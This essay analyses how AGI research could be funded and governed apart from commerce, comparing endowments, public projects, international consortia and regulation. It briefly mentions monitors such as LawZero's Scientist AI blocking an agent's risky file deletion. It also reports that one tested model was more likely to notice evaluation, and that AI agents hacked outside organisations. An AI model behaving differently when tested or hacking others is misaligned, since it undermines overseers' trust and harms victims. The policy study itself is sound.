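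In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its recent models with less computing than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published similar data and proposed using it to set limits on development. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms.

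An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on one chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million. OpenAI's donors gave almost that much up to 2021.

However, "most" models may not include the best ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, commented on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. He guessed that a larger model, whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, would need about 15 times as much. At the same price, that run would cost about $2 billion. Anthropic may also be unusually efficient. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes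 it trains models with less computing than its competitors do.

Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A better algorithm may halve the cost of the final training run, but researchers may have to test hundreds of ideas to find it. By the estimates above, Anthropic spends enough on research computing to pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations every two to four days.

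The cost of AGI research without sales depends on whether the laboratory has to lead the field. A laboratory that followed others could read about their discoveries, avoid most of the failed experiments, and might build a strong model for a few hundred million dollars. But companies now keep many of their methods secret. A laboratory a year behind also could not decide how anyone built the first AGI, though it could still study safety, train specialised models for science, or give the public an alternative to commercial systems.

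A laboratory without customers could also use more of its computers for research. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies must divide scarce chips between initial training, later training and answering customers' requests. OpenAI could have waited another year and trained a much larger GPT-5, but it was under intense market pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025. Without that pressure, a charity with the same number of chips could have waited.

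### What an endowment could pay for

The OpenAI Foundation is the only charity with anything like the necessary wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion. If the foundation could sell all of it for that amount, invest the money and pay out 5% a year, as many endowments try to do, it would have about $8.4 billion a year to spend.

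| Yearly amount | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Budget of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | About $1.6 billion |
| The Foundation's payout at 5% | $8.4 billion |
| Anthropic's research computing, at the rate of late 2026 (rough estimate) | $13 billion to $24 billion |
| OpenAI's total costs in 2025 | $34 billion |
| Anthropic's total operating expenses, at the rate of late 2026 | $70 billion |

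This sum would pay for five laboratories the size of CERN, which runs the world's largest particle accelerator with money from its member states. It is twice what Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. But it would cover only about six weeks of Anthropic's current expenses, or between a third and two thirds of its current research computing.

The gap is widening quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that the company's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026. OpenAI's has been tripling every year, and no endowment grows that fast. If the Foundation instead spent its capital to match Anthropic's compute spending, at $40 billion in the first year and $160 billion in the second, it would run out of money before the second year ended.

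The Foundation also could not realistically sell at the full price. Without its rights to future shares, the payout falls to $7 billion. Quickly selling the shares it already owns would lower their price and weaken its hold on OpenAI's board.

The money would still have come from commerce, because OpenAI's shares are valuable only if investors expect it to sell a lot of AI. But the laboratory need not help sell AI as a result, just as many universities funded by oil or steel fortunes don't have to help sell oil or steel. Once the Foundation had exchanged its shares for a mix of other investments, its laboratory could publish a finding that hurt OpenAI without losing much income, which it can't do while the Foundation keeps the shares.

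### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Before OpenAI existed, DeepMind funded its AGI research by joining a company rich enough to pay for it, rather than by selling products. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale. They began negotiating for more independence around 2015, when Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet.

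The negotiations lasted about six years. The founders proposed, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A month later, The Wall Street Journal revealed the negotiations and reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

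DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts, and its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. An independent DeepMind would have needed another funder, and Google had no obvious reason to keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled. DeepMind's researchers could have resigned together, as OpenAI's researchers threatened to do in 2023, but they would have needed another sponsor with similar computers.

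Under Google, DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and released its predictions free of charge. A wealthy owner can evidently protect research from product deadlines for a long time. But Alphabet's shareholders always had a claim on whatever DeepMind produced, and Google could end the protection at any time. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group built the Gemini models that Google sells. The publication delays that DeepMind's researchers described in 2025 came after the merger.

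The founders' best chance to get a guarantee was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. They obtained promises then, but no legal structure that would still hold if Google changed its mind.

### Safe Superintelligence and its patient investors

Ilya Sutskever tried to fund AGI research by finding investors who would wait for a product. When he and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and the company would do nothing else until then. They argued that this would free it from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure.

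Investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia backed the plan with $1 billion in September 2024. By April 2025 the company was valued at $32 billion, and Alphabet and Nvidia had also invested.

Sutskever's company had raised about $7 billion by August 2026, enough to keep Anthropic running for about five weeks, but he thinks such comparisons are misleading. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that his rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and research into product features, so the gap in computing for basic research is much smaller than the totals suggest. The estimates for Anthropic partly support him, but his company raised less in two years than Anthropic probably spends on research computing in one.

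In the same interview, Sutskever gave two reasons the plan might change. The first was that superintelligence might take longer than expected to build. This is a financial concern, since investors may not wait ten or fifteen years. The second was that he saw value in letting the public experience powerful AI before then. This resembles OpenAI's case for gradual release and would apply to a charity too. The hints of a coming product in August 2026 suggest that the plan may already be changing.

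The structure has another weakness, even if the investors stay patient. A company that sells chatbots can earn a return without building AGI, but Safe Superintelligence has nothing else to sell, so its investors get their money back only if it builds superintelligence, changes its plan or finds a buyer. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta soon afterwards. The structure removes the pressure to launch something every few months, but it makes the investors' whole return depend on the most dangerous technology and on someone's eventual decision about when it is safe to sell.

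### LawZero

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is not expected to make a financial return for anyone. It started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. That would pay for roughly a fifth of one training run of 10²⁶ operations. Donors can have interests of their own, as Tallinn does as an early investor in Anthropic, but they have no claim on anything LawZero invents.

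LawZero can operate on so little money because it is not trying to build a general-purpose agent. Its main project, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, is a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system should be less confident when several theories fit the data equally well.

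Such a system could also supervise other AI systems. If an AI agent running a company's computers tried to delete a set of old files, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm. If the operators had set a limit of one in 10,000 and the estimate was one in 500, the Scientist AI would block the deletion.

LawZero's early output was mostly theory, including a long February 2025 paper in which Bengio and others set out the design. Theory can show why a system without goals would have no reason to deceive people, but it cannot establish the two claims on which the design's safety depends: that developers can train a system that stays free of goals, and that its probabilities will be accurate in situations nobody has seen before.

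Bengio expects the work to need a larger budget eventually. He has said that the supervising system must be at least as intelligent as the agent it supervises. He has also said that LawZero's first task is to show that its methods work on smaller models, so that donors, governments or companies will pay for a frontier-scale version. LawZero has therefore postponed the problem of cost, because if its methods work, it will need either much richer donors or help from the companies it wanted to be independent of.

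### Paying for safety research alone

A less ambitious form of separation would leave companies to build AI but fund other people to study how to make it safe, which would take much less money. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Based on the earlier estimates of what that computing costs, this share comes to between $0.8 billion and $1.4 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation's hypothetical payout could cover that six to ten times over. However, one week may not be typical, and companies can define safety work broadly or narrowly.

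*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for governments to set up companies that work only on safety and may not build AGI. These companies would design secure test environments, mechanisms that shut a system down when it behaves dangerously, and tools for understanding how models reach their decisions. The proposal puts American private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars in public and philanthropic spending on safety. It argues that researchers have no reason to play down a risk if their employer isn't racing to build AGI.

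It also admits that these companies would struggle to hire. Shares made up almost two thirds of Anthropic's spending on staff in the third quarter, and a nonprofit cannot offer them. Some researchers will accept less money to do work they believe in, as many academics do, but an independent institute would probably lose some of its best people to the companies it was meant to check.

Access to models is a harder problem than money. Kaplan published the results of automated tests for bad behaviour in four related Claude models. The larger models did better, with the smallest scoring 3.19 and the largest 2.67 on a scale where lower is safer. He calls this preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was the most likely to notice it was being tested. Either way, researchers who can afford to study only small models may draw the wrong conclusions about large ones. The strongest models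 are also not on sale. According to 机器之心, in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179 for the best model it sold.

Outsiders can study such a model only if its developer lets them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Such access would give independent researchers much of what they need without the expense of training frontier models. But the developer can still choose the evaluators, limit what they publish or end their access, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

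Independent funding works best for research that needs no permission, such as theory, methods for inspecting downloadable models, and tests that others can repeat. But it cannot make companies use the results. If a supervising system has to be as capable as the model it watches and check everything that model does, it could roughly double the cost of serving customers. Anthropic already spends 58% of its revenue on computing, so even a developer that believed in the safeguard would find it very expensive to adopt while its rivals did without it.

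## Should governments or an international body take over AGI research?

Governments could pay for AGI research without selling anything. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so matching Anthropic's whole budget of about $70 billion would take 1% of that. Governments can also order private laboratories to stop, which no charity can do.

In principle, governments also have more reason than shareholders to pay for safety. In the earlier example, safety tests costing $50 billion were worth only $10 billion to the company's owners but $1 trillion to the world. The United States produces about 26% of the world's output, by Bostrom's figures. If it would suffer the same share of the harm, a US government that owned the company and cared only about Americans would value the tests at $260 billion and pay for them. It would refuse to pay $300 billion for the same tests, although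 they would be worth $1 trillion to the world. An international body would have reason to pay even that.

This reasoning assumes that governments act on their citizens' long-term interests, and the history of nuclear power gives some reason to doubt it.

### Six designs

Two of the main proposals are named after twentieth-century American projects. The Manhattan Project was the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Intelsat was an organisation of governments that built the first global network of communications satellites.

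| Design | Who pays | Who governs | Who may use the results | Private laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research body like CERN | Member states, perhaps with companies | A council of member states | Members under licence, or everyone | Carry on |
| Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) | States that sign a treaty | An international body | All signatories, after safety checks | May not train advanced models |
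| National project like the Manhattan Project | One government | That government, probably with its armed forces | Whoever that government chooses | Join the project or work for it |
| Consortium like Intelsat | Member states and other investors | Member states, with votes based on investment | Members, with limited access for other cooperating countries | Work under contract |
| Bengio's network of nonprofit laboratories | Mostly governments | Independent boards | Members of the network | Carry on under stricter rules |
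| Public ownership | A government that buys or seizes the companies | A public agency or state company | The public, on the government's terms | Become state property |

Labels like "CERN for AI" can describe different kinds of institution. Brundage points out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that such a project could be a government agency or a nonprofit, and could start from scratch or build on the existing industry.

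Supporters of outright public ownership often argue that AGI belongs to everyone because developers train it on what humanity has written. But buying Anthropic alone would cost about $1.4 trillion at the offer price, and the buyer would also take on its $895 billion of commitments. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A purchase would also give the current owners their fortune immediately, even if AGI never arrived.

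### A CERN with commercial rivals

CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. Its member states could agree to this fairly easily because no company wanted to sell the products of a particle accelerator. A CERN for AI, however, would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world.

International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years and several research programmes that would try different routes to trustworthy AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives so far fall far short and that Europe needs a single large research centre.

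*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Bengio, 2025) proposes that mid-sized powers in Europe and elsewhere pool their computers, researchers and data. It estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each, which would add more than six times what those six countries had.

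The most expensive training run was projected to cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A group of rich countries could afford that. But the projection leaves out the experiments behind each run, which cost Anthropic far more than the runs themselves.

Abecassis and colleagues note that their partnership would have no duty to pursue short-term profit or market share. But they also say it would bring members stronger economies, more influence in negotiations and greater military capabilities, and they warn that latecomers risk lasting weakness. Those aims would give members other reasons to hurry, and could put a laboratory under pressure to race even if it had no customers.

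In early December 2026 seven European countries launched EFAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory. Governments will provide computing time, and private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. That is about a thirtieth of the budget proposed for a CERN for AI, and roughly what Anthropic spends on computing every ten days. Private partners appear to be supplying most of the cash, so EFAI's independence from commerce will depend on what they get in return.

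### A world monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that one international facility should do all the world's advanced AI research. Governments would sign a treaty and forbid everyone else to train models using more than a set amount of computing. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Cloud companies already track large training runs and could block them. Later, the member governments would also control the supply of AI chips.

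The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and redesign them until researchers could prove them safe. It would build more capable models only after that, and if the proof failed it would stop and wait for new ideas. Its first products would be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which it could share with every member at almost no cost.

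A monopoly would have no rival to beat, so this design would remove the race that causes much of the danger in Gan's model. But the ban would be very hard to enforce. At the chip price used earlier for Anthropic's models, a training run of 10²⁴ operations now costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would cover many companies and universities. Better algorithms also keep making small runs more powerful, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which would bring in still more people. They admit they have little evidence that safer designs will work, and they do not discuss whether governments would agree to the plan.

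Governments considered a similar monopoly in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to power plants. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. With AGI, the leading country may likewise want to keep its lead until controls are working, while its rivals may refuse to stop their research until it gives up that lead.

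Putting all the research in one place also means that one group's mistakes go unchallenged. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, an idea partly taken from Bengio. In Bengio's version, the laboratories would develop defences against dangerous AI without replacing the companies. That would be much easier to set up because no company would have to close, but the companies could still make the mistakes the network was meant to defend against.

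### One country's project, or a consortium it leads

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. By March 2025, according to Aguirre, AI already had as many people and as much money as a dozen Manhattan Projects. A national project would therefore mostly take over work companies were already doing, and its main effect would be to change who directed it.

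Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests considering Intelsat as a precedent alongside CERN and the Manhattan Project, because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the 1960s but chose to share one, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Member governments invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return.

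Votes depended on use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1%. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, which it could get only with some European support. On some questions, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share. The Europeans could therefore delay the United States on those questions, but not block it if those three countries supported it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously, and in 1973 a new agreement capped the American vote at 40%.

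Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AGI. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do the work. The shares would be divided as follows.

| Shareholder | Part of the shares |
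|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Countries that agree to the ban on frontier training | 10% |
| Other governments, companies and individuals | 23% |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would take two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The founders' consent may be the only real check. Only countries could vote, so if companies and individuals bought the entire 23% available to them, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. It would still need the consent of five of the other eight founders. Those founders could also shut down the project's data centres, and each would keep part of the encrypted model so that the United States could not simply take it.

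The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause at dangerous moments. This is a considerable risk, since the members might never agree to pause.

Commerce would also remain in this design, because the contractors would make a profit and the member governments would expect a return on their shares. Intelsat lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

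### Should a government own part of the laboratories?

Most governments are far from taking over AGI research and have mainly given researchers more computing power. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that lends computing power to academics. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and data in a programme called the Genesis Mission, which would train AI models for science. Europe's public supercomputers include Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips. The European Union has also planned a body called RAISE to support AI in science, which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the research centre of a CERN for AI. These programmes help scientists who cannot afford to rent chips, but they leave companies in charge of frontier development.

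OpenAI has proposed closer financial ties between AI companies and the US government. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). The shares would start a public wealth fund to pass some of the gains from AI on to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had been talking with White House officials for more than a year about donating 1% to 5% of itself. Altman argued that this was the best way to share AI's benefits, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026).

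A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $70 billion, or roughly $200 for every American. That is too little to replace anyone's wages, though the stake's value could grow enormously if AGI took over much of the economy.

Partly owning companies could give a government a reason to go easy on them, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The federal government already has a similar reason, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If it required the $50 billion of tests, it could lose up to $10.5 billion in tax, and a 5% stake would add at most $2.5 billion to that loss. Both amounts are far smaller than the $260 billion that the tests would be worth to Americans.

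However, officials may not make that calculation. A fund's share price is public every day, and voters who receive a yearly payment from it would notice a fall. The US government had restricted sales of certain AI chips to China for national security reasons, but in August 2025 it agreed to license those sales in return for 15% of the revenue. It was now earning money by relaxing a safeguard.

Evidence from pollution regulation suggests the conflict is real. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared publicly and privately owned facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. Public facilities broke the rules significantly more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Fines may work badly on a public body that can pass the cost to taxpayers, and its managers can complain to politicians when a regulator becomes strict.

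A state that profits from AI companies therefore probably has a stronger conflict of interest when it oversees them, but the size and terms of its stake matter a lot. A small non-voting stake, held in a fund separate from the regulator, would add little to the financial interest the state already has through taxes. Full ownership would be much riskier, because the same government would build the system, profit from it and decide whether it was safe.

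### The agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission had two of those jobs. A 1954 law required it to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. In 1957 the Commission published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. When its experts revised the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors companies were planning, they estimated that an accident could kill as many as 45,000. The Commission did not publish the revision, and the public saw it only in 1973.

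The Commission had no shareholders, and its officials would not have become richer if more reactors opened. But they had a mission to promote nuclear power, and bad news threatened that mission. This strongly suggests that removing profit is not enough to make an organisation honest about danger. A public AGI project whose leaders had promised to beat a foreign rival would have a similar reason to hide bad test results.

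Congress abolished the Commission in a law that took effect in January 1975, and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to a different agency. But after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. Many of its staff had come from the old Commission.

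The lesson for AGI is to give safety decisions to a separate body before the project starts. Neither MAGIC nor Forethought's consortium clearly does this, since the organisation that builds the system would also decide whether it is safe. A national project could have an outside regulator, but that regulator would have to stop a programme that the president might consider vital to national defence.

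### A public project with a commercial competitor

The Human Genome Project, an international, publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, is a more encouraging precedent. It began in 1990 and was expected to take 15 years. In 1998 a new company, Celera, promised to do the same work in three. The public project sped up, and the two announced rough drafts together in June 2000. The public scientists released new data within about a day, while Celera sold access to its database and restricted what others could do with it.

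Celera's restrictions on each gene ended when the public project read the same gene and released the result, which took at most about two years. This let the economist Heidi Williams compare genes that Celera had temporarily controlled with genes that had always been public. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), she estimated that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. For example, about 3% of the genes that Celera had controlled were later used in a diagnostic test, compared with about 5% of other genes first read in the same year. Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once it became public, in case Celera's genes had simply been less interesting.

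Her estimate compares Celera's genes with how the same genes would have fared if they had been in the public domain from the start. But without Celera, scientists might have had to wait longer for some of them, and competition probably sped up the public project. Gene patents also restrict use, but a later study by Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that they had no significant effect on follow-up research.

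Still, the public project limited how long a company could control basic knowledge, without closing the company. A public AI laboratory could do the same by publishing safety methods or good models for medicine. The comparison is weaker for AGI itself. Both teams were reading the same genome, so the public could have everything Celera had within two years, whereas frontier models keep improving. Publishing a gene was also fairly safe, while publishing a model that can attack computer networks would give it to criminals. And people who fear a race would want to avoid a public project that speeds up because a company has entered the field.

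### Power, secrecy and the military

A government that controlled AGI could use it to run its police, armed forces and propaganda with very few people, so a leader who wanted to stay in power would need much less cooperation from others. Elected politicians might not know what the project was doing. Bostrom points out that only a few leaders in Congress knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Truman learned of it only when he became president.

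Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than any single member, because each country will demand protection against the others. This is a good argument for choosing a consortium over a national project, but a less convincing one for choosing it over private companies, which have no army and which governments can still regulate. Forethought itself lists concentration of power among its main hesitations.

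Military priorities would be hard to keep out of a government-run AGI project. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lose a contract, but the head of a government laboratory who refused would probably lose their job. An international project could copy CERN's ban on military work, but the ban might not last, because a system that can do most intellectual work can also plan a war.

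Secrecy is a problem for every proposal for a public body to build AGI. MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups and threaten them with prison if they leaked information. The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, failed to keep its secrets, although Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as proof that a large programme can. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb's design, and Stalin knew about the project before Truman did. Strict secrecy may therefore fail to stop a determined rival while preventing outside scientists from finding mistakes. One remedy would be to let a group of experts with security clearance from several countries inspect everything and report to their own governments.

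### Speed and staff

International science can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, in 1985. In 2006 the partners signed the agreement to build it, and ITER now expects to begin research in 2034. An EU envoy said Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China in AI (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). If that is right, EFAI will have five to fourteen months left when it opens in the second quarter of 2027.

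Intelsat shows that governments can move faster when they want to. Its members signed an interim agreement in 1964, launched a satellite the next year and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. They saved time by starting with a small group and leaving the hardest questions for a later treaty. The American company managing the system also helped by ordering the first satellite before anyone signed. Slowness also matters much less for a project with a monopoly, and MAGIC's designers would welcome some delay.

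A public laboratory would also struggle to hire people who can earn millions in shares elsewhere. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic because 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the count includes people who left home decades ago and have well-paid jobs in California. Some might return for a good salary and a purpose they believed in, especially if they distrust the companies. Few would return if the project had far fewer chips than their current employer.

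Even CERN has partnered with a company, the French developer Mistral, on CERN's own AI for science. Forethought's consortium would address the staffing problem in a similar way, by leaving researchers at their current employers and buying their work. The US government buys most of its weapons this way. It owns almost none of the large defence companies, but it places inspectors in their factories, decides which foreigners may see their technology and can make them put its orders first. It could do much the same at an AI laboratory without owning shares in it.

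## Can regulation do the work without changing who owns the labs?

A government can change what a profit-seeking AI laboratory does without owning it. It can order the company to take precautions and penalise it for skipping them. It can make the company pay for the harm it causes, which adds the victims' losses to the company's costs. It can also forbid the company to combine businesses whose interests conflict, which takes away a business that gave managers a reason to hurry.

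### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on how companies develop the most capable models.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
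| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, the way a drug company must before selling a drug. The state laws also let each developer choose most of its own precautions. A company that does not want to spend $50 billion on extra tests can leave them out of its published framework and skip them without breaking any rule.

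Publishing frameworks still has some effect, because customers and journalists can compare them, and an employee who sees managers ignoring their company's framework can report it with some legal protection. Deadlines for reporting incidents help only once a company knows what has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to find that out after the attack on Hugging Face.

California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so they may fall outside the law, although Anthropic can still apply its framework to them. The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

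The reach of the European rules is less clear in other respects. After AI agents hacked outside organisations in 2026, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, but not the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had already begun.

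### Eight minutes of revenue

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California can fine up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's rate of sales in late 2026.

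A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is larger than the cost of obeying. In the earlier example, running the safety tests would have left the owners $40 billion worse off. A regulator that caught half of all violators would need to fine them more than $80 billion to make the tests worthwhile. No AI law sets fines anywhere near that large. Present fines may be large enough to enforce duties that cost little, such as publishing a framework, especially because a company caught breaking the law also gets bad publicity.

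The power to block a product would be much more effective than fines. In the example of the delayed model, the six-month delay cost $20 billion, ten times the largest fine the EU could impose on a company of Anthropic's size. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to give the US government the power to block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

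### Would Washington override the states?

Lawyers call this pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a similar plan in the House of Representatives, which one safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Earlier attempts had failed, including a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

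Congress had passed neither draft by early December 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, have stressed the need to regulate AI. Whether pre-emption would weaken the rules depends on what replaced them. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress turn the state laws into federal law, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A single national standard would spare companies from following several sets of rules, but if it overrode state law, states could not add stricter rules when the standard proved too weak.

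Meanwhile the White House has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It commits them to independent audits and internal controls, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

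### Promising less to regulators

California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less there than in a voluntary policy, where a broken promise carries no fine. OpenAI now has both a voluntary policy for the most severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

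| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Models covered | Includes models still in development | Mainly models released to the public |
| Response to the highest level of hacking ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Withhold release until safeguards make the risk acceptable |
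| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them where it judges deeper testing necessary | OpenAI "may" consult them |

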